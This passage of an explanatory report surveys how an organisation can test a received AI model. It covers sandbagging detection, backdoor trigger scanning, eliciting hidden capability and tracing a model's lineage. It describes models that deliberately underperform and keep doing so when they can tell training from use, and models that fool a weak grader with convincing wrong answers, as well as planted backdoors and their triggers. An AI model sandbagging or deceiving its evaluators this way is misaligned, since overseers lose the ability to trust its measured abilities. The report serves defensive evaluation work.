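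The blue team ran out of time to do this training for the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak. Taylor and colleagues did the training after the game and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of an increase in score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 on some of the reasoning problems. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. A gain of 10 points might therefore mean that a model had been sandbagging, or just that the demonstration helped it.

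The choice of training task also matters. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its scores on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but Oak, which held back only on those exercises, gained almost nothing on them from training on other tasks. If the agency is worried about hacking ability, it needs a demonstration of a hacking task. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise either sandbagger's scores, although earlier studies had found this useful.

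Soopal and colleagues found a case in which training failed to recover the hidden capability. They fine-tuned a sandbagging model on 50 correct maths solutions that did not mention an audit, and its accuracy when an audit was mentioned fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. In an earlier test on 25 questions, adding the audit notice to the training examples recovered 20 points. Cedar and Oak held back under ordinary test conditions, so ordinary demonstrations were enough. If a model holds back only in a special circumstance, the demonstrations may need to reproduce that circumstance, which the tester may not know.

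Training was still the blue team's most effective way to detect sandbagging, although it worked better for removing sandbagging. UK AISI adds in its summary that demonstrations are hard to produce for open-ended work, and that outside testing organisations don't always have permission to train the model.

### Adding noise and rephrasing questions

Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024 that testers add random noise to a model's weights. This normally makes a model perform worse, but a sandbagging model may improve, because the noise can disrupt whatever is holding its performance down before it does much damage to the ability. The tester needs the weights and a test with a reliable score, but no examples of sandbagging.

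The usual measure is an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. A ratio of 1 means noise never helped. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method after their game, with a modified kind of noise, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. This difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of results overlapped too much to classify an individual model by its ratio. For models merely instructed to sandbag, they typically saw a ratio of about 2. Each estimate also requires many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute when a task is long.

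The group that studied lie detectors has also developed Cross-Context Consistency (C³), a check that needs only black-box access and asks the same question in several different wordings. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares a sandbagging model to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. An employee who is really struggling has trouble with the same things each time, but one who is pretending has to keep deciding where to hold back, and those decisions won't always match.

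The simplest version of C³ converts the answers into embeddings and averages the distances between them. A high average counts as evidence of sandbagging. This version needs no training data or adjustment for each model. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, the method still gave a usable signal where other black-box methods failed, both on models instructed to sandbag and on models fine-tuned to do so.

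C³ depends on pretended weakness being less consistent than real weakness. That seems reasonable for a model that works out how to fail each question, but it is less obvious for one like Cedar, which learned to reproduce a weaker model's answers and may not be deciding anything. Soopal and colleagues describe C³ as the strongest current black-box detector, but they didn't test it. They suggest testing it next against hidden behaviour that adapts.

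### Scanning for backdoors

Sandbagging at least leaves a low score for testers to question, whereas a backdoor may leave no sign until its trigger appears. A scanner from Microsoft uses the model itself to narrow the search for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

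1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output. These may contain pieces of the trigger.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
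4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the questions:

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

Attention here measures how much the model draws on the candidate string while processing the question. Entropy measures how random the model's output is. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model processes it separately from the question and gives a nearly fixed answer that has little to do with its normal one.

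The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88 percent) in models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which is closer to what the agency would worry about. On one family of models with the fixed sentence, it found 100 percent of the backdoors, while two earlier scanners found 92 and 33 percent. The researchers had planted all but two of the 47 backdoors themselves, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

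The scanner needs the model files and the ability to run them, but not the trigger or any examples that set off the backdoor. However, its last step requires some idea of what the backdoor might do. To detect the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how alike the model's answers became, and to detect insecure code, it used a separate program that finds security flaws. A backdoor with some other effect would need its own measure.

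Trained backdoors are less exact than the ones in the theoretical proofs, which makes them easier for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the search doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more specific, and that the scanner mainly targets fixed phrases.

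Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. It also notes that a model file can contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. A recipient should check for this with a conventional malware scanner before loading the model.

A trigger may be a subject or a style of writing rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the first part of Microsoft's approach, with shorter outputs and a kind of trigger that the scanner wasn't mainly designed for. Still, the result suggests that the approach depends heavily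 on the model having a fixed phrase to memorise.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoor triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the tester already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what activates it. Their methods recovered the triggers in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

It may even be possible to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Both models tested were small, with fewer than half a billion parameters, and Khilar, who worked alone, describes a weakness that the method doesn't fix. The method detects a trace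 of one planted phrase, so it would not give a recipient the missing list of what a model can do.

### When hidden behaviour is rare

The chance that a flagged model has hidden behaviour depends on how common such behaviour is, as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the models organisations receive have hidden behaviour, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have hidden behaviour, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, or about 8 percent, would have hidden behaviour.

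The detector misses 10 models that are hiding something and passes 8,910 clean ones, so the chance that a model that passes is hiding something is about 0.1 percent, down from 1 percent before the test. This holds only if the 90 percent hit rate applies to the supplier in question, and a supplier who trained the model to evade that detector could make the hit rate much lower.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the few cases the detector still misses. If it flagged 1 percent of clean models, nearly half of all flags would be real. But showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent requires testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean tests. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent.

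A recipient could also run a second detector on every flagged model. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 81 of the 90 real cases and 99 of the 990 false ones, so 45 percent of the models flagged twice would be real cases. But different detectors may well be wrong about the same models. In the auditing game, Baobab was harmless, yet the transcript readers found its answers suspicious and its double negatives also set off the probes.

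## Experiments on drawing out a model's full ability

If a detector often flags harmless models, a recipient can't be sure what to do about a flag. The agency could instead try to get the highest score it can from its coding model on the hacking exercises, without trying to determine whether the model is hiding anything. If the score is high, the agency should limit which systems the model can reach, whether the earlier low score came from sandbagging or a careless test.

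### Why a test score is a lower bound

If the coding model solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises, it can solve at least those 30. A different prompt, better tools or a second attempt might bring the total to 60. Nobody can try every combination, so testers only ever know the left-hand side of

best score in the settings tried ≤ best score in all possible settings

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it can do with better methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without tools or examples often succeed with better elicitation. Testers can measure how much known methods raise the score, but not how much of the gap remains. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore calls for testing dangerous capabilities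 at the upper limit of what a model can do.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might exist.

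A score can also be too high. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or the tester may have tried twenty prompts and reported only the best score. Testers usually guard against lucky prompts by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that ability can only be inferred from a benchmark score, not measured directly. The lower bound therefore applies to tasks like those in the test, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers.

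### From better prompts to repeated attempts

The easiest step is to run the model as its developer recommends, with the right prompt format and the highest reasoning setting. Small details can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The next method is to put worked examples in the prompt, which takes little more effort but can lower scores. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, told several models to do badly on a general-knowledge test and then tried to recover their scores. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27 to 73 percent but lowered a Mistral model's from 24 to 16 percent. A tester should try several prompts and keep the best result, and should not assume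 that a longer prompt is better.

Tools and agent software take more work because somebody has to build and debug them. An agent needs a way to run commands, read the results and keep track of what it has tried. The right tools depend on the task. OpenAI had found web browsing very helpful for biology questions, but when it tested its open-weight model on hacking exercises, browsing turned up useful information only 4 percent of the time.

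A larger token budget lets the model reason for longer and take more steps. The tester can plot the score against the budget to see whether the budget is limiting the model's score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that budget was too small to show the model's full ability.

Repeated attempts multiply the cost of everything before them. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

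1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5 percent and k = 20, the chance of at least one success is 64 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 59 attempts. The agency's model might therefore look harmless in a test that allows one attempt and still be dangerous to leave running overnight.

The formula works for a single problem, but not for the average score on a set of problems. Suppose a model can never solve half the problems and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. Its average score on one attempt is 25 percent, from which the formula predicts over 99 percent after 20 attempts. The true figure is about 50 percent, because more attempts don't help with the problems the model can never solve.

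Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, and the agency can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. Picking the one good design for a new payment system out of twenty is much harder.

### Training password-locked models

Fine-tuning takes more resources than any of these, because it needs training hardware and usually correct solutions to learn from. To measure how well it works, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which later served as the sandbaggers in the auditing game. The first ones had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model when the prompt lacked the password. The researchers tried to recover the full ability without using the password. According to Taylor and colleagues, van der Weij and colleagues showed around the same time that models can lower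 their performance to match a less capable system.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, which are correct solutions written by a person or another model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Taylor and colleagues later saw the same effect in their auditing game. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

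The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of the locked model's ability training could recover. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often well below its own full ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. If the agency trained the model on mediocre solutions its staff had written to the hacking exercises, the resulting score could still be far too low.

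Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. This fits the result of the auditing game, where training on other tasks failed to unlock the model that held back only on hacking.

A tester who has no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the answers that score well. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability on coding and explaining errors in code. It worked less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths, so the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to strengthen.

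### When cheap methods beat training

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues extended this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they built "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several elicitation methods on Mistral models of both kinds, with the following accuracy in percent:

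| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

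A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. Attention heads are the parts of a network that draw information from earlier tokens. The last method looks for heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms, and trains only small adjustments to those heads.

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. The apparent conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues may be due to question format, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks, and fine-tuning had needed hundreds of demonstrations in that format. The new method from Niyigaba and colleagues did best on only two of the four models, and no method did best on all four. A tester who stops at the first success, or goes straight to the most expensive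 method, may therefore miss the highest score. The agency should run the cheap methods even if it can afford to train.

### Training with a teacher weaker than the model

A recipient may have neither good demonstrations nor a reliable way to mark answers, especially if the model is better at the task than the recipient's staff. Ryd and colleagues studied this situation in 2026. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the experiment, which again used two teams. The red team trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 percent of cases when instructed to. The blue team tried to recover the model's true ability on Olympiad maths, science questions and programming. It had ten verified solutions and a weaker model as supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B.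 The red team knew the blue team's training methods in advance, so it could prepare for them.

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1-8B's answers, maths | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the ten verified solutions | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, maths | Almost nothing in nearly all runs |
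| Supervised fine-tuning on a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning failed on its own. When a weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced it, so the model's reward rose but its accuracy didn't. The model almost never produced a correct answer when the ten verified solutions were the only standard, so training had nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand got the model to produce correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

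Ten verified solutions recovered nearly as much as the two-stage method with much less work, which may make this the most useful result for a recipient. An agency with experienced programmers could produce ten good solutions to routine coding problems, though it might need outside help with hacking.

These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the red team gave it clues that distinguished the two, recovery under the very weak supervisor fell from 88 to 36 percent on maths and from 99 to 60 percent on science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept its ability to sandbag afterwards. A recipient that trains its own copy should therefore use the same instructions, formats and surrounding software in training as in everyday work. According to The Decoder, the researchers also caution that their tasks were short and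 that a model trained narrowly to sandbag may do so more superficially than one that learned to deceive on its own.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most that a hostile recipient could get out of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions of the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Refusal rates would have been a poor measure because abilities suppressed by safety training can return after modest further training. The researchers assumed an adversary with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

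On a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

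Training helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points.

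Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They think this many attempts might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI rates a model High if it considers that the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The company was judging its own product against its own threshold, although it published its results and the weaknesses of its method. Its training sets were small and its agent software was simple, so the models may have been capable of more than the tests showed.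 It also didn't give rival open models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison than it was.

The estimate will also become outdated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this kind of test as replacing the real adversary with a team at least as capable. OpenAI's researchers could plausibly stand in for a well-funded group working in 2025, but no team can stand in for everyone who will work on a published model over the following years, with methods that don't exist yet. A recipient that adopts gpt-oss now can treat OpenAI's figures as a starting point, but should test again with current agent software.

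### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Training can also give a model an ability it didn't have. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that should behave differently whenever its prompt mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success after training would show nothing about the original model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, argues that fine-tuning can expose things that no test of the unchanged model can, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

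The amount of training needed gives some indication, which is why a jump after one demonstration counted as evidence in the auditing game. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring in bits how much a model took in from its training. An answer to which the model gives probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so a probability of 1 in 8 costs 3 bits. The measure is

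excess description length = cost of the answers as the model learns − their cost under the final model

The first term uses the model's predictions for each answer before it has trained on that answer.

Suppose 100 training answers take 0.1 bits each to encode under the final model, or 10 bits in total. If the model already had the ability, the first five answers might take 3 bits each and the rest 0.1, for an excess of about 15 bits. If it had to learn the skill, the first sixty might take 3 bits each, for an excess of 174 bits. The paper explores the measure in toy models, and real cases will often fall between these two.

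How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If the agency publishes its own version of the weights, others can train them further, so the agency should consider abilities that take little training to add as well as those already present. If it runs a fixed copy on its own servers, a score that comes mostly from teaching the model new abilities exaggerates the risk.

### Planted locks and real ones

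Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers locked themselves, and these locks may be easier to remove than whatever limits an ordinary model's performance. Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested this with small models of 18 million parameters. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small. They also note that their locked models had been trained specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than usual. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

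A method can also fail on planted locks but work on a model that underperforms without being told to. Adding noise to the weights recovered almost nothing from the locked models in the table above, but Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, report that it recovered the full performance of the 120-billion-parameter Mistral Large in a setting of this second kind. Success or failure on planted locks therefore doesn't reliably predict how a method will do on other models.

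Redwood Research gives three conditions for treating a model's score after training as close to its maximum. The model must hold back on the training tasks if it would hold back on the test, the training must penalise it for holding back, and the penalty must change its behaviour. The first condition can fail by bad luck. If a tester trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on another five, a model that sandbags on only one of the ten may never do so in training. The second fails when the demonstrations or marking are worse than the model's own best work. Training a model to copy people may even lower its score, since models sometimes do better with methods that people wouldn't use. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants.

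### Recipients that cannot train the model

Many recipients can't use methods that require training the model. Training a large model takes several times as much memory as running it, and some licences forbid modification. The agency's host sells only outputs, so the agency would have to rent hardware and train a downloaded copy. It could do this only if the fine-tuner has published the weights and the licence allows it.

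If that isn't possible, the agency could ask the fine-tuner, or an outside laboratory with access to the weights, for results after training on hacking tasks. If nobody will supply them, the agency should assume the model is more capable than its own tests show and leave a margin when it decides which systems to connect. None of the experiments gives a standard size for that margin.

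## Tracing where a model came from

Another party's test results help the agency only if it knows which model they came from. Records are usually the easiest way to establish that. If records are missing or doubtful, the agency can compare the models directly.

### Records, hashes and signatures

Most published models come with a model card, a page where the maker describes the model's training, intended uses and test results. A bill of materials is a more formal list of a product's components and where each came from, in a format that software can search. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. The agency's bill of materials should name the original model, the fine-tuning data and any later compression. If someone then finds a flaw in the original, the agency can quickly see that its own model may share it.

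The maker writes these documents, though, and can leave things out. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) notes that model cards may omit the model the maker started from, and that accounts of the training data are often incomplete. A model's origin can matter a lot to customers. Semafor reports that the company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

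A record also has to be tied to a particular set of files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same string. The agency can check a very large download by comparing 64 characters. But an attacker who can replace the model on a website can often replace the hash published beside it.

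A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. It works as follows:

1. The developer's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files as well as the weights.
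2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, which the developer publishes with the model.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature with the developer's public key.
5. It recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The recipient also has to check that the public key belongs to the developer. Signers who don't want to manage long-lived keys can use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login and records the signature in a public log. The recipient then checks that the certificate names the expected signer.

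If every check succeeds and nobody has stolen the signer's key or login, the recipient has exactly the bytes that the signer released. Signature checks don't test what the model can do, so a developer can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

Signatures also don't connect one version of a model to the next. The agency could verify the first company's signature on the original and the second company's signature on the fine-tuned version, and still have only the second company's word that it made one from the other. When the host quantizes the weights, it creates new files with new hashes, so the second company's signature doesn't cover them. The host could sign its own files and state which files it started from, but the agency would have to trust that statement too.

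### Comparing the models' answers

A lineage test looks for evidence of descent in the models. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so a derivative tends to go on answering like its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this tendency that needs only black-box access:

1. The tester picks a large number of short, random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be a bad prompt, because almost any model continues it with "be".
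2. The tester sends every prompt to the suspect model, the candidate parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect's token matches the candidate's, and how often it matches each control's.
4. For each control, a one-sided statistical test asks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate more often than with that control, by more than chance would explain.
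5. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control.

Suppose the agency's model agrees with the named original on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. For two shares μ and μ₁ measured on T prompts each, with average p̄, the test statistic is

z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T)

Here the difference is 0.08 and the square root is about 0.022, so z is about 3.6. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a difference this large in the candidate's favour would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

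Testing against more controls makes a misleading chance result more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues use a stricter threshold as the number of controls grows. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10, or 1 in 200. The test against the closest control passes easily, and the tests against the others, which agree with the suspect less often, pass by a wider margin.

The statistics only rule out coincidence, and two models can also agree because their developers trained them on similar text. If the counts had been 560 and 540 out of 1,000 prompts, z would be 0.9, which is unremarkable. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, z would be 2.8, and a two-point difference might be enough for a model to be identified as the parent. When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts, they found more of the real derivatives but also got more false parents.

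The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found the parents of 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct. When the tester checked for a particular parent, as the agency would, nearly all the positive results were correct, and the share of derivatives found stayed about the same.

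The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of parents identified correctly fell to 55 percent in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in a more varied collection. The agency should use other coding models as controls, because any two coding models might look like parent and child when compared with models that rarely write code.

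The test can also fail when the models receive prompts in different formats. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reran it with plain text for the original models and chat formatting for many of the suspects. When the source was a model without instruction training, the AUC was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. When every model received plain text, the AUC over all the sources was 0.988. A host that adds its own instructions to each request could cause a similar mismatch, so the agency would do better to run the test on downloaded copies of both models if it can get them.

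### Shared mistakes and close relatives

In their own method, Zhang and colleagues look for mistakes that a derivative has inherited. Any two good models will agree on many correct answers, so agreement on an unusual wrong answer is better evidence that they are related. Stemma takes its name from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use inherited variants to trace which copies descend from which.

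The tester searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for ones where the original model clearly prefers the same wrong answer whatever order the options come in, and where an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. The tester then asks the suspect model 40 of these questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it gives the original's answer. In one example, a derivative of a Qwen model matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10. With 40 random questions, the gap was smaller, at 32 matches to 21.

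Across 770 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, the method detected 88 percent of the related pairs at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the unrelated ones. It did slightly better on a set that included different system prompts and sampling settings. The tester needs only text from the suspect model but needs token probabilities from the original. The agency can get those probabilities because the original's weights are public.

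A model may have more than one ancestor. For instance, the agency's fine-tuner might have started from someone else's derivative of the named original. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) check whether any model in a pool of candidates is unusually close to the suspect model. If so, they move the closest one to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the check on the rest until none stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

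Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor in the pool with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. In practice this depends on the ancestors still being measurably closer to the suspect than unrelated models are. A method that only compares answers cannot find an ancestor if heavy retraining has wiped out the resemblance or if the tester left that ancestor out of the pool.

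Wu and colleagues show how hard it is to pick out the exact parent. TokenPrint gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and records the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. For each prompt, the similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true parent came first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative from the same developer. When they removed the true parent from the candidates, a relative from the same developer came first in all five cases. The top-ranked model may therefore be only a relative of the true parent.

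Models trained separately on identical data can resemble each other more than a fine-tuned model resembles its parent. The separately trained models had an average similarity of 0.48, meaning that about 13 of their 20 tokens matched. Fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39, and models with no known connection averaged 0.22. Answers alone can therefore narrow a model down to a family, but they can't prove that one model inherited another's weights.

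### Comparing the weights

If the agency can download both models, it can check directly for inherited weights. A network's weights are set to random numbers before training. If two networks start from different random numbers, their hidden units (the artificial neurons in their middle layers) end up in unrelated orders, even if they learn from the same data. But a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

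*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to calculate exactly how likely a resemblance between two models would be if they were unrelated. The simplest version makes many copies of one model and shuffles their hidden units, which leaves their behaviour unchanged. If the two models are unrelated, the unshuffled model should resemble the other no more than its copies do, and the chance that it resembles the other more than all of 999 copies do is 1 in 1,000. A faster version matches up similar units in the two models and checks whether they appear in the same order.

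The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The test also confirmed that a leaked Mistral model, Miqu-70B, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

A second test from Zhu and colleagues first lines up the corresponding parts of the two models, so it works even when their architectures differ. It can also show which parts are related, and it identified the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had used to build a smaller one. The test has no exact error guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed as they should be for a valid test.

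These tests count a distilled model, one that learned from another model's outputs, as independent if it started from its own random weights, but Stemma's benchmark counts it as a relative. Before relying on a negative result, the agency should check which definition the test uses.

### When the supplier hides the origin

Most of the evidence on lineage tests comes from models with openly stated origins, but some developers try to hide where a model came from. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China explicitly aimed to conceal a model's origins in at least one paper.

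| Test | Access to the suspect model | Guarantee against error | Suppliers who hide the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text | Limits mistakes due to chance, but not those due to similar training | Mainly tested without them |
| Qiu and colleagues | Text | Limits the chance of missing an ancestor, given enough prompts | Benchmark of openly documented derivatives |
| Wu and colleagues | Top-ranked tokens, or internal states for the main version | None | Models with documented origins |
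| Zhang and colleagues | Text | None | Outside the scope of the tests |
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Weights | Exact, for models trained in the usual way | Disguise can defeat it |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Weights | None | Held up against the disguises tried |

Disguising a derivative generally makes it look less like its parent, so a strong match is still good evidence that two models are related. The lack of a strong match doesn't rule out a connection that the supplier has a reason to hide. The agency may have more to fear from a supplier that falsely claims its model derives from a well-known one. If the model doesn't match the named original, the agency would have reason to demand an explanation and to stop relying on the original's test results until the supplier gives one.

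### What a derivative inherits

Once the agency knows the parent, it has a first estimate of what the derivative can do. It can also compare the two models' scores, which could have exposed Cedar in the auditing game. But the derivative may score higher than its parent, particularly if it has since had extra training in code.

A model's parent is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than to its abilities. DeepSeek-R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or gives the government's position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes derivatives of DeepSeek-R1 that were trained further to refuse fewer of these questions and can still reason as before.

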